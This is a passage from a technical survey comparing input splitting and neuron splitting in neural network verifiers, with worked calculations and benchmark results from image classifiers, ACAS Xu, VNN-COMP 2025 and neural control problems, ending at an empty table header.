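A wider box also tends to leave more neurons unstable, which makes activation splitting harder. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) observe in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* that each split tightens the relaxation less when many neurons are unstable, because the looseness from the other neurons remains. Strong correlation between neurons can offset this, since fixing one may also fix others, as it does in TwinStream.

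The best split also depends on how long the verifier takes to compute the new bounds. On image networks, where each linear program takes longer, reluBaB solved nothing despite having the tightest bounds. Ferrari and colleagues therefore adjust each neuron split's expected improvement for the computation it requires. A fair choice between input and neuron splits needs the same adjustment, because after an input split the verifier has to recompute the ranges in every layer to get the full benefit, whereas after a neuron split in a late layer it can keep the earlier ranges and update only the layers that follow.

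## Why input splitting fails on image-sized inputs

Image classifiers have far more inputs than the networks on which input splitting does well. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Verifiers usually check whether the network's label stays the same when every pixel may change by up to a small amount. The input box then has 784 or 3,072 dimensions, and halving it along one of them barely narrows the output range.

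### How little one cut removes

A rough calculation, which has no published source, gives the size of the effect. Suppose the output is close to linear over the box and each of the d inputs adds the same amount s to the width of the output range. The total width is then ds, and halving one input's interval removes s/2, or 1/(2d) of the total.

| Inputs | Share of the width that one cut removes | Width left after 20 cuts on every branch |
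|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 6.25% |
| 784 | 0.064% | 98.7% |
| 3,072 | 0.016% | 99.7% |

Twenty cuts on every branch produce about a million boxes. With five inputs, each box is 16 times narrower than the original in every direction, but with 784 inputs, each is almost as hard to verify as the original. A good rule would cut the most influential pixels first, but even if the 20 chosen pixels each had ten times the average influence, 87% of the total width, weighted by influence, would remain.

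Linear relaxation reproduces the linear part of the output range exactly, so that part adds no error. The relaxation is loose only where neurons are unstable, but the same calculation applies to the input of each neuron. If an unstable neuron's input range has width W, one cut moves one end of that range inwards by W/(2d). The neuron becomes stable only if zero lies within that distance of the end that moves. If zero is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range, a cut stabilizes one unstable neuron in ten for a network with five inputs, but only one in 1,568 for a network with 784.

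The few neurons that a pixel cut stabilizes were already nearly stable, so they contributed little to the looseness. The largest error of Neurify's relaxation, −ul/(u − l), is W/4 for a neuron whose range has width W and is centred on zero. For a neuron that one pixel cut can stabilize, it is at most about W/1,568, nearly 400 times smaller. Activation splitting can directly split the neuron with the large error.

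Bunel and colleagues give two other reasons. One is that lookahead takes a long time to score every input. For a CIFAR-10 image, it computes 6,144 trial bounds each time it chooses which input to split. Smear values avoid this problem.

The small effect of each cut is a better explanation than the one they consider more important, which is that the inputs are only a small share of the places where a verifier could split a large network. That can't be the main explanation, because input splitting works well on ACAS Xu networks, where the share can be even smaller. The five inputs make up less than 2% of the possible splits in an ACAS Xu network with all its neurons unstable, while pixels make up at least 14% in their larger MNIST network, which has 784 pixels and 4,804 neurons.

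### Early results on MNIST

Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons each, which classified 98.28% of the test images correctly. ReluVal proved that the label stayed the same for 956 of 1,000 random test images when every pixel could change by 1 grey level, and for 721 when every pixel could change by 2. For larger changes, the share of images it could verify fell quickly towards zero and more runs timed out.

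Wang and colleagues also report that ReluVal verified 39.4% of 5,000 images for changes of up to 5 levels. If these are the same 1,000 images at five sizes of change, ReluVal verified only 293 of the 3,000 cases with changes of 3, 4 or 5 levels.

Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 956 proofs needed a cut, but probably very few did. By the calculation above, a search 20 levels deep would narrow the ranges by about 1%, so it could help only with images that the first bound had narrowly failed to prove. The results are therefore better evidence about ReluVal's equations than about its splitting. The steep fall also fits this reading, since doubling the permitted change doubles the width of the box, and halving one pixel's range at a time can't make up for that.

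Bunel and colleagues ran a direct comparison on two networks trained to resist small changes. Both have two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, with 4,804 ReLU neurons in the larger network and 1,226 in the smaller. The permitted changes ranged from 0.11 to 0.175 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 28 to 45 grey levels, which is much larger than in ReluVal's test.

They first tried all the methods on easy properties, with a limit of 100 seconds:

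| Method | How it splits | Result on the easy properties |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | inputs, by lookahead | solved some, but far fewer than MIPplanet |
| Planet, Reluplex, reluBaB, Neurify | neurons | solved none |
| MIPplanet | neurons, inside a mixed-integer solver | solved all, by selection |
| ERAN | neurons, inside a mixed-integer solver | about as good as MIPplanet |
| BaBSR | neurons, by estimated gain | better than MIPplanet |

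MIPplanet's perfect result on the easy properties is uninformative because Bunel and colleagues defined these properties as the ones MIPplanet could solve within 100 seconds. Surprisingly, the input splitter beat four tools that split on neurons. Having thousands of neurons to choose from didn't help these tools. Three of them lack BaBSR's way of estimating which neuron will tighten the bound, and Bunel and colleagues found Neurify's gradient scores much less effective than BaBSR's.

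The test is weaker evidence against input splitting than it appears, because slow bound computation may have hurt BaBSB as much as its choice of split did. BaBSB solves many linear programs for each new box. One linear program took 0.17 seconds on the smaller network and more than 2 seconds on the larger one, so the time limit allowed fewer than 600 on the smaller network and fewer than 50 on the larger. BaBSB could therefore have examined only a handful of boxes.

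Only BaBSR, ERAN and MIPplanet went on to the full sets of 1,200 and 1,000 properties, with a one-hour limit. BaBSR did best overall. On the smaller network, its lead shrank as the properties became harder, and MIPplanet was slightly ahead on the hardest ones. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's estimates become unreliable after many splits. On the larger network, where the linear programs were slow and left time for few splits, BaBSR beat MIPplanet throughout.

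### How verifiers treat images now

Later work mostly took the matter as settled. Ferrari and colleagues call input splitting inefficient for high-dimensional inputs and consider only ReLU splits. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, also split only on ReLUs, in 690 problems on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They study the order in which to process subproblems. Trying the ones most likely to contain a counterexample first made verification up to 25 times as fast on MNIST and up to 80 times as fast on CIFAR-10. As expected, it helped most on properties that turned out to be false.

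The tool descriptions in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, show the same preference, except for CORA's. PyRAT already reserved input splits for small problems. CORA combines both kinds of split, and its developers entered it for two sets of image classifiers, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Their description doesn't separate the effects of input and activation splits, so we can't tell how much the input splits contributed.

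### Cuts along other directions

The verifier could instead cut on a combination of pixels, such as by separating images that are brighter than the original on average from those that are darker. If the output depended only on average brightness, this cut would halve the output's range in each part, while a cut on a single pixel would reduce it by 0.064%.

A network's neurons respond to many different patterns, and a split based on one neuron helps another only if their weights are similar. If every pixel may change by up to r, consider neuron A, which adds up all 784 changes, and neuron B, which adds half of them and subtracts the other half. Both sums range from −784r to 784r. Splitting the input region where A's sum is zero halves A's range but leaves B's unchanged. B reaches its extremes when the added pixels all change by r in one direction and the subtracted ones by r in the other.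 A's sum is zero at both of these points, so both halves contain them. For a neuron whose weights agree with A's on 90% of the pixels, the same split would shrink the range by 40%.

If neuron A is in the first layer and switches on where its sum is zero, this slanted cut is the same as splitting on A's state. Slanted cuts do help on images, but the most useful ones are largely activation splits. Slanted cuts also need a bounding method that can use a slanted constraint, because the two parts are no longer boxes. After the cut, the image can still vary in 783 other directions.

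### When the image can vary in only a few ways

Input splitting still works on images when the property restricts how the image may change. Rotating a picture changes nearly all of its pixels, but a single number, the angle, determines every change. The rotated versions therefore form a curve in the 784-dimensional space of images. Halving the range of angles roughly halves the range of every pixel, so d is 1 in the rough calculation and one split halves the width.

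Brightness and contrast changes are the easiest case. Each pixel value p becomes αp + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. A linear layer in front of the network can compute this exactly, so the combined network has only two inputs, α and β. This also helps activation splitting. By the formula for hyperplanes, a first layer of 512 neurons has at most 131,329 on/off patterns with two inputs, compared with up to 2⁵¹² with 512 or more inputs.

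Rotation is harder because pixel values don't depend linearly on the angle. To find a pixel's new value, the calculation rotates its position back into the original picture, where it usually falls between four pixels, and takes a weighted average of their values. This average is a wavy function of the angle, with a kink wherever the rotated position crosses from one group of four pixels to the next.

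Balunović and colleagues handled this in 2019 with a tool called DeepG, which encloses each pixel's value between two lines. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe its steps for the lower line:

1. Rotate the picture by a number of sampled angles and fit a line that stays below the pixel's value at all of them, as closely as possible.
2. Compute a Lipschitz constant for the gap between the pixel's value and the line.
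3. Use that constant in a branch-and-bound search over the angle to limit how far the value can fall below the line between the samples, and lower the line by that amount.

A verifier then carries the lines for all pixels through the network by linear relaxation. To cover a wide range of angles, it splits the range and repeats the process for each piece. The same method works for other transformations, and *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepG to find ranges of transformations that provably fool a network.

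Cohen and colleagues rewrote DeepG for graphics processors. They replaced the linear programs in step 1 with a formula and the search in step 3 with a fixed grid of angles that the processor can evaluate all at once. Their version, Super-DeepG, was up to 526 times as fast, although part of that comes from running DeepG on an ordinary processor. The table gives its results on the first 100 test images of each set:

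| Images | Permitted change | Pieces | Proved | Correct without any change | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation by up to 30° either way | 10 | 86% | 98% | 0.13 s |
| MNIST | rotation by up to 30° either way | 60 | 98% | 98% | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation by up to 10° either way | 20 | 65% | 74% | 1.90 s |
| MNIST | shift by up to 1 pixel in each direction | 100 | 98% | 99% | 1.34 s |

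Splitting the rotation range into 60 pieces instead of 10 was enough to prove the property for every MNIST image that the network classified correctly to begin with. A finer grid in step 3 made much less difference. The pieces were all the same size, so a search that split only the difficult ones further might have needed fewer.

### Finer cuts or tighter bounds

Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, argue against splitting the range into many pieces because each piece needs its own call to the verifier, and these calls are slow if the verifier uses mixed-integer programming. They instead bound each pixel with several lines (two on each side in their tests), again using Lipschitz optimization to ensure the bounds are sound, and call the verifier once.

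Without any cutting, the extra lines raised the share of MNIST images that the verifier could prove within 30 minutes. On a network with two convolutional layers, the share rose from 20% to 48% for rotations of up to 10 degrees and from 0% to 32% for small shifts. The gain was at most six percentage points on a network with two fully connected layers, which could withstand only very small changes.

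The two approaches can be compared on the 30-degree MNIST rotation. The network has two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 200 neurons. It classifies 98 of the 100 images correctly.

| Method | Pieces | Images proved, out of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 10 | 86 |
| One line on each side, with a mixed-integer verifier | 10 | 89 |
| Two lines on each side, with a mixed-integer verifier | 10 | 91 |
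| Super-DeepG | 60 | 98 |

The tighter verifier gained three images and the extra lines two more, while finer cuts gained twelve with no improvement in the bounding method. They also took less time, at 0.40 seconds per image compared with 28.3 for the method with two lines, though the two ran on very different hardware. (Batten and colleagues describe the ten pieces as 3 degrees wide, which would cover only half of the range from −30 to 30. Cohen and colleagues use 6 degrees, and their rerun of DeepG with that width reproduced the 86 images, so 6 is probably right.)

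Finer cuts have another advantage on wide ranges. Batten and colleagues' bounds enclose a convex region no matter how many lines they use, and a convex region can't closely follow a pixel value that rises and falls several times. Cutting the range gives each piece its own region. But cutting is worthwhile only if the verifier can bound each piece quickly, so Batten and colleagues' objection still holds for slow verifiers.

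Fast bounds can also be too loose for any number of cuts to help. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, built a verifier called FGV that is quick enough to use during training. It bounds pixels and neurons by plain intervals and relies on very small pieces. On a CIFAR-10 network without FGV's special training, Cohen and colleagues measured how far this goes for rotations of up to 10 degrees:

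| Verifier | Pieces | Images proved | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 10,000 | 6% | 0.57 s |
| FGV | 100,000 | 19% | 5.39 s |
| FGV | 1 million | 23% | 44.4 s |
| FGV | 10 million | 23% | 443 s |
| Super-DeepG | 20 | 65% | 1.90 s |

In exact arithmetic, splitting into smaller pieces should eventually prove every property with a positive margin, so rounding is a likely cause of the halt at 23%. If FGV uses single-precision numbers, as GPU programs often do, neighbouring numbers near 10 are about a millionth apart, which is half the width of the smallest pieces.

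By contrast, on MNIST, with a network trained using FGV's method, FGV was 85 times as fast as Super-DeepG, although it needed 240 pieces to match what Super-DeepG proved with 30. The training had made the network easy to bound with intervals, so the simpler method was good enough.

A search over a few transformation parameters can handle much larger networks if it only runs the network and doesn't have to bound its neurons. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) searched for the worst combination of transformations on 18 classifiers of full-sized photographs. Their tool took a few seconds on average for ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network. As with DeepGO, such a search is a proof only if its limit on the network's slope is reliable.

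The advantage shrinks as the property allows more kinds of change. Splitting each parameter's range into ten pieces makes 100 boxes for a shift, which has two parameters, but 10 million for a combination of rotation, scaling, shearing, shift, brightness and contrast, which has seven. A proof about rotation also doesn't cover arbitrary changes to individual pixels, so these results don't answer the usual robustness question.

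### Controllers that take camera images

A network that steers from a camera has thousands of inputs, but the picture depends mostly on a few facts, such as where the vehicle is and which way it is facing. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) uses this to verify a network that steers an aircraft along a runway. It trains a second network, the generator, to produce the camera picture from the aircraft's state and a few latent inputs, which represent other variation in the scene. Feeding the generator's output into the controller gives a single network whose only inputs are the state and the latent inputs. With two state variables and two latent inputs, the input region would have four dimensions, one fewer than in ACAS Xu.

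Methods for controllers with few inputs then apply unchanged, and they proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway from a large region of starting states. The property also becomes easier to write down. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) points out that many safety requirements concern positions and angles, which are hard to express in pixels.

The generator makes the network deeper, though, so having few inputs doesn't guarantee a short search. The proof also covers only pictures that the generator can produce. The 2021 work compares generators with a recall metric, but a better score doesn't prove that a generator can produce every real picture. As future work, it proposes adding small pixel changes around each generated picture, which would cover more of what a camera might record but would again require an interval for every pixel.

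## Comparisons of whole tools on small-input problems

Comparisons of whole tools help engineers choose a verifier by showing which finishes first on the problems tested, but they are weaker evidence about splitting than experiments inside one solver. On ACAS Xu, the input splitter ReluVal clearly beat Reluplex in 2018, but nnenum, which splits on neurons, had some of the shortest times in the 2025 competition.

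### ReluVal against Reluplex

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to networks with ReLUs. Wang and colleagues compared it with ReluVal on the ten properties from Katz and colleagues and five new ones, and ReluVal was faster on all 15. The table gives total times for the original ten and for property 12, where the gap was largest. "Over" marks the properties on which Reluplex timed out.

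| Property | Networks | Reluplex (seconds) | ReluVal (seconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | over 443,561 | 14,603 | over 30 |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 1 |
| 3 | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 2 |
| 4 | 42 | 13,920 | 442 | 32 |
| 5 | 1 | 23,213 | 217 | 107 |
| 6 | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 4,729 |
| 7 | 1 | over 86,400 | 9,240 | over 9 |
| 8 | 1 | 43,200 | 40 | 1,069 |
| 9 | 1 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 7 |
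| 10 | 1 | 23,683 | 11 | 2,165 |
| 12 | 1 | 2,556 | 0.1 | 24,580 |

(The 43,200 seconds for property 8 are exactly 12 hours, so Reluplex probably hit a time limit there too.)

Wang and colleagues report an average speedup of 200 times, but none of the usual averages gives that number. If we treat runs that timed out as finishing at the time limit, the median speedup over the 15 properties is 107 and the mean is about 2,300. In total running time, ReluVal is only 8.5 times as fast, because property 2 took two thirds of ReluVal's total.

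Some of the speedup may come from hardware. ReluVal ran on a server with 16 processor cores and can spread its boxes over all of them, while Reluplex is hard to run in parallel. If Reluplex used one core, ReluVal may have needed more total processor time on properties 2, 3 and 9, where the speedup was below 16.

The largest speedups are weak evidence about splitting for another reason. ReluVal finished property 12 in a tenth of a second, so it probably needed few input splits. Its speed there came mostly from its bounds, and a tool that combined those bounds with neuron splits might have been just as fast.

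### Neurify's 20-fold gain

Neurify's average 20-fold gain over ReluVal on ACAS Xu can't show how much its new bounds and its new split each contributed. We would need to test all four combinations. They are easy to work out for the earlier network whose output, ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y), must not exceed 5.5 for x and y in [0, 1]. After one split, the upper bound in the worse part is:

| Bounding method | Cut y at 1/2 | Split on the first neuron |
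|---|---|---|
| ReluVal's constants | 5.5 | 5 |
| Neurify's relaxation | 5.3 | 5 |

Replacing both ReluVal's split and its bounding method with Neurify's lowers the bound from 5.5 to 5. Replacing only the split also lowers it to 5, while replacing only the bounding method lowers it by less than half as much. The relaxation could matter more in a network with many unstable neurons, because splitting on one neuron leaves all the others unstable. If the ACAS Xu version still split on inputs, as seems likely, none of the 20-fold gain came from the new split.

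### nnenum: exact sets and neuron splits

The best case for activation splitting on ACAS Xu is nnenum, which Stanley Bak and colleagues introduced in 2020. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), nnenum's core method computes the set of values that a network can reach and describes it with star sets.

A star set stores every value in a layer as a linear function of the inputs, along with a list of linear constraints on those inputs. At first, the constraints are just the sides of the input box. The exact form of the method works as follows:

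1. A layer's weighted sums change the linear functions but not the constraints.
2. For each neuron, linear programs find whether its input can be positive, negative or both.
3. If both are possible, the method makes two copies of the star. One gets the constraint that the neuron is on and keeps its linear function. The other gets the constraint that the neuron is off and replaces the function with 0.
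4. At the output, a linear program checks the property on each remaining star.

In the network above, only the first neuron is unstable. In the star where it is on, the output is 3x + y and the inputs must satisfy 2x ≥ 3y. The maximum is 3.67, at x = 1 and y = 2/3. In the other star, the output is x + 4y and the maximum is 5. Both maxima are exact because the method uses no relaxation.

Having few inputs helps exact activation splitting as well as input splitting. The linear programs in exact activation splitting use the network's inputs as variables, so a program for an ACAS Xu network has only five variables, even in the last layer. Each split adds a constraint but no variable. Having few inputs also limits the number of on/off patterns that can occur.

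*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) gives some idea of how many activation patterns a search may have to visit. Its algorithm moves from one linear piece of the network to the next and solves linear programs on each. After visiting 10,000 pieces, it had found a violation in most of the networks that break property 2. For properties 3 and 4, it found violations in the first piece. These counts are far below the 10³⁸ patterns that are geometrically possible, but a proof would have to cover every piece in the region.

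nnenum avoids much of this enumeration by combining exact stars with faster, looser bounds. It also uses zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat sides, and in 2024 its developers added bounds similar to CROWN's linear relaxation. Its current speed is therefore not a pure test of exact splitting.

Star sets can also prove many cases without any splits. *NNV* (2020) presents another verifier based on star sets and tests three approximate methods on all 45 networks. Each property holds on only 42 of the networks, so no sound method could prove it on more than that.

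| Approximate method | Property 3 proved | Property 4 proved |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 2 | 1 |
| Another abstract domain | 19 | 0 |
| Approximate stars | 29 | 32 |

With the best of these bounds, about 70% of the proofs need no split of either kind.

### What the competition tools split

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In the 2025 edition, described by Kaulen and colleagues, the organizers ran the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer within the time limit, with no bonus for speed, and lost 150 points for each wrong answer.

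The tool descriptions and earlier papers give a rough picture of who splits what:

| Tool | Split | How the tool or team chooses |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | inputs or neurons | no rule stated |
| PyRAT | inputs or ReLUs | inputs for smaller networks and problems |
| CORA | inputs and neurons | both at the same time |
| NeuralSAT | mainly ReLUs | inputs for small problems such as ACAS Xu |
| nnenum | ReLUs | exact star sets combined with faster bounds |
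| NNV | ReLUs | exact star sets if its approximations fail |

None of the teams states the number of inputs at which its tool switches between splitting inputs and splitting activations. PyRAT's developers say only that they can select different modes for different benchmarks, and that the tool uses heuristics such as ReCIPH to choose where to split the input.

α,β-CROWN can split inputs, split neurons or, for smaller networks, solve a mixed-integer program that starts from tight neuron bounds. The team entered every benchmark but doesn't say which method it used on each, so a good result on ACAS Xu may not have come from input splitting.

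CORA has a similar complication. It bounds many subproblems at once with zonotopes on a graphics processor. It also repeatedly shrinks the region that could contain unsafe inputs, which can remove part of a box without a split. The seven tools that Kaulen and colleagues ranked don't include Marabou, a solver that *NNV* tested alongside Reluplex and ReluVal.

### ACAS Xu in 2025

The ACAS Xu set has 186 questions, covering properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. The time limit was 116 seconds per question.

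| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Share solved | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 100% | 6.0 s |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 47 | 100% | 5.9 s |
| nnenum | 139 | 47 | 100% | 0.9 s |
| PyRAT | 139 | 46 | 99.5% | 6.0 s |
| CORA | 137 | 46 | 98.4% | 10.9 s |
| NNV | 71 | 39 | 59.1% | 14.2 s |

Tools with different ways of splitting solved all or nearly all of the problems, so the scores don't show whether splitting inputs or activations works better. The gap between nnenum and NNV is much larger, although both use star sets, so the choice of split can't by itself explain nnenum's success. How the developers combine exact and approximate bounds, and how efficiently they implement them, must matter a great deal.

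The seventh tool, SobolBox, works mostly by sampling the network, and when it reports that a property holds, this is only a confident guess. It solved 86.6% of the questions and gave one wrong answer. The success of sampling is another sign that most of these questions are no longer hard.

Individual times show differences that are not visible in the scores. These times include the start-up times above. The property numbers are based on the assumption that the questions appear in order, which is consistent with their answers.

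| Question | Property | Answer | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | holds | 7.8 s | 18.0 s | 10.6 s | 12.3 s | 1.5 s |
| 35 | 1 | holds | 8.7 s | 20.4 s | 76.1 s | 19.9 s | 3.3 s |
| 43 | 1 | holds | 8.3 s | 21.5 s | 57.1 s | 17.3 s | 61.5 s |
| 49 | 2 | fails | 6.6 s | 114 s | unsolved | 17.7 s | 1.2 s |
| 182 | 7 | fails | 6.4 s | 94.6 s | 31.6 s | 13.7 s | 32.7 s |

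nnenum was usually the fastest on property 1, but on question 43 it took about 20 times as long as on question 35. PyRAT found question 35 the harder of the two. NeuralSAT proved both in about 20 seconds, yet barely finished question 49 before the time limit. A tool's average speed is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on a particular network, and someone with a hard problem may do better by running two different tools than by giving one of them twice as long.

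Start-up time also distorts the ranking on easy questions. On question 7, CORA took longer than α,β-CROWN in total, but excluding start-up, CORA took 1.4 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 1.8.

Many of the questions barely test splitting. For properties 3 and 4, nnenum typically finished in 1.5 seconds or less, including start-up, and PyRAT often needed less than a second after start-up. In 2018, ReluVal averaged 453 seconds per network on property 3. The newer tools had better bounds, different hardware and new implementations, so the shorter times reflect seven years of progress in verifiers rather than the merit of either split.

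### Other benchmarks with few inputs

The 2025 competition had several other sets with few inputs, some with much larger networks. The table shows how many questions each tool solved. A dash means the results have no entry for that tool.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Questions | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 18 |
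| CCTSDB | 2 | 39 | 39 | – | 39 | – | – |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| cGAN | 5 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | – | 17 |
| cersyve | 2–6 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 11 | – |
| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | 80 | 80 | – | – | – | – |
| safeNLP | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,070 | 978 | 982 | 976 |

(CORA also gave one wrong answer on cersyve and one on safeNLP.)

PyRAT and nnenum are the most useful pair to compare because both ran on the same type of machine, with 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor. Judging by its description, PyRAT splits inputs on problems this small. On ACAS Xu, nnenum was usually much faster than PyRAT. On TLLVerifyBench, PyRAT solved every problem, while nnenum found all 17 counterexamples but proved only one of the 15 properties that hold. NNV, which also uses star sets, proved none of those 15.

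The networks in TLLVerifyBench have only two inputs but up to 67 million parameters, so size is a likely reason for the reversal. Exact activation splitting has to account for the many boundaries between a large network's linear pieces, even when the input region is two-dimensional. Input splitting can ignore those boundaries wherever the bounds are good enough. This result is the competition's best evidence for input splitting, although PyRAT's bounds may also have helped. The TLLVerifyBench networks also have an unusual structure, since they select among a set of linear functions and their weight matrices contain many zeros.

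The cGAN set fits the same pattern. Each network generates a camera picture from a distance and four noise values, then estimates the distance from the picture. The largest has 68 million parameters. On one property that holds, PyRAT took 9.9 seconds and nnenum took 221 seconds. However, the input ranges are small, and PyRAT needed only about four seconds beyond start-up. It may have finished with few cuts or none, so its speed here may be due more to its bounds than to input splitting.

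safeNLP has 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. Here, nnenum proved 340 of the 433 properties that hold and PyRAT 331, a much smaller difference than on TLLVerifyBench. α,β-CROWN proved them all within the limit of 20 seconds each. With this many inputs PyRAT may have split on ReLUs instead, so the result doesn't locate the point at which input splitting stops being useful.

### Tuning, hardware and counterexamples

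The teams choose their own settings, often separately for each benchmark. In 2025, they had to fix them before the organizers released the final test questions, but the ACAS Xu properties and networks have been public since 2017. Ladner and colleagues describe the same practice in 2026, with settings supplied by the tools' authors. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set the deadlines at 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for tool scripts, which also left time for tuning. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no such tuning. For the other tools, a high score shows what experts can achieve, and a new user with default settings may get slower results.

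Machines that cost the same can also favor different methods. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV ran on machines with a graphics processor and half as many CPU cores as the machines used for PyRAT and nnenum. Tools that bound thousands of boxes at once benefit from the graphics processor, while nnenum's linear programs run on the CPU cores. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) removes this difference by running every tool on a single thread. It also tests its own tool, an extension of Neurify, by switching off one component at a time, including the splitting heuristic. This makes the causes of a speedup easier to identify, though using a single thread puts tools designed for parallel work at a disadvantage.

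About a quarter of the ACAS Xu properties have counterexamples, which a tool can often find without splitting. NNV, for example, first runs the network on a fixed number of samples. On one violated property, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and nnenum each took at most 0.3 seconds beyond their start-up time. A comparison of splits should therefore report proofs separately from counterexamples. Four of the seven tools proved all 139 properties that hold, so their proofs can be compared only on running time.

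ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes easy benchmarks harder by replacing stable neurons with unstable ones without changing what the network computes. The true margin stays the same, but the bounds become looser and activation splitting has more neurons it may need to split. On the 220 questions in the 2025 set, α,β-CROWN solved 171, PyRAT 77, nnenum 24, CORA 6 and NNV 4. The set mixes modified ACAS Xu networks with image classifiers and some unmodified originals, so we can't tell from these totals which kind of splitting works better with the extra neurons. Running each tool once in each splitting mode on the ACAS Xu networks alone would be far more informative than another perfect score on the original 186 questions.

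## Case studies in neural control

A neural network that controls a physical system often has only a few inputs, such as position, speed and angle. Each command the network outputs changes its next inputs, so the verifier has to bound the whole loop, including the equations of the physical system (the "plant" in control engineering).

### Why control problems suit input splitting

Neural controllers used as verification benchmarks tend to have few inputs. ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers of controlled systems, has a neural controller category with 12 benchmarks. Most have between 2 and 6 state variables, and none has more than 12. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the controllers as fairly simple, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

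Activation splitting applies to less of a control problem, because the plant equations contain sines, cosines and products, but no ReLUs. A vehicle with speed v and heading θ, for example, moves along one axis at the rate v·cos θ, and no finite number of splits makes this expression linear. Many controllers are also smooth. Seven of the 12 problems that Akinwande and colleagues tested in *Closing the Loop* (September 2026) have controllers with sigmoid or tanh activations.

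Smoothness also makes each input cut more effective. Over an interval of width w, a straight line through the two ends of a sine curve stays within w²/8 of the curve. Halving the interval therefore reduces the largest possible error to a quarter, while the gap around an unstable ReLU only halves.

At each step, CLIPPER, the verifier in *Closing the Loop*, can cut the range of a state variable or split a neuron, and it picks whichever it estimates will improve the bound more. On the ARCH-COMP problems, it never split a neuron. Akinwande and colleagues explain that most of the looseness came from the plant. In the unicycle problem, a model of a car, only 7 of the controller's 500 neurons were unstable in the first pass. But the starting box there is at most 0.05 wide in any variable, which helps to keep neurons stable. The result might differ with a larger box or a larger controller, and nobody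 tested how CLIPPER would perform if forced to split neurons.

### Pushing a set of states forward

Reachability analysis starts with a box of possible initial states and computes a set that contains every state the system can reach after one step, then after two, and so on. The system is safe if none of these sets touches a forbidden region. Each step starts from the previous step's overestimate, so the error can accumulate.

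A loop with one state variable shows how quickly the error can grow. Suppose the controller outputs u = −x/2 and the next state is x + u. The state halves at every step, so from [−1, 1] it can reach only [−1/2, 1/2] after one step. A verifier that bounds the controller and the plant separately gets [−1/2, 1/2] for u and adds it to [−1, 1], which gives [−3/2, 3/2]. The computed set grows by half at every step, while the true set halves, because the calculation ignores that u always pushes x towards zero.

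Suppose the verifier cuts [−1, 1] into N equal pieces first and follows each one separately. The centre of each piece halves correctly at every step, and only its half-width, 1/N at the start, grows by a factor of 1.5. The table shows the largest distance from zero in the combined result:

| Pieces | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 57.7 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
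| True value | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Using ten times as many pieces reduces the error about tenfold, but the error still grows at the same rate per step. To keep the computed set inside [−1, 1], the verifier needs about 58 pieces for 10 steps and about 3,300 for 20. With several state variables, the piece counts for each variable multiply, so 100 pieces per variable make 10,000 boxes for two variables and 100 million for four.

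A better method stores each state as a function of the initial state. In this loop, the state after t steps is exactly x₀/2ᵗ, so no splitting is needed. In a real system, the sines, products and activations add some error, and splitting only has to reduce that error.

Keeping only a box after each step loses information even if the step itself is exact. This is called the wrapping effect. If the system rotates a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result is 41% wider than the square. After eight such rotations, the true square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. Tools avoid much of this growth by using sets with slanted sides, such as zonotopes, or sets with curved sides.

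### Which ARCH-COMP tools split the initial set

Four tools took part in 2026, and a fifth, NNV, in 2025. The table lists proofs for which the developers report how many pieces they used, plus one for which they report no splitting. The times are from 2026 except for NNV's.

| Benchmark | State variables | Width of the initial box | Tool | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
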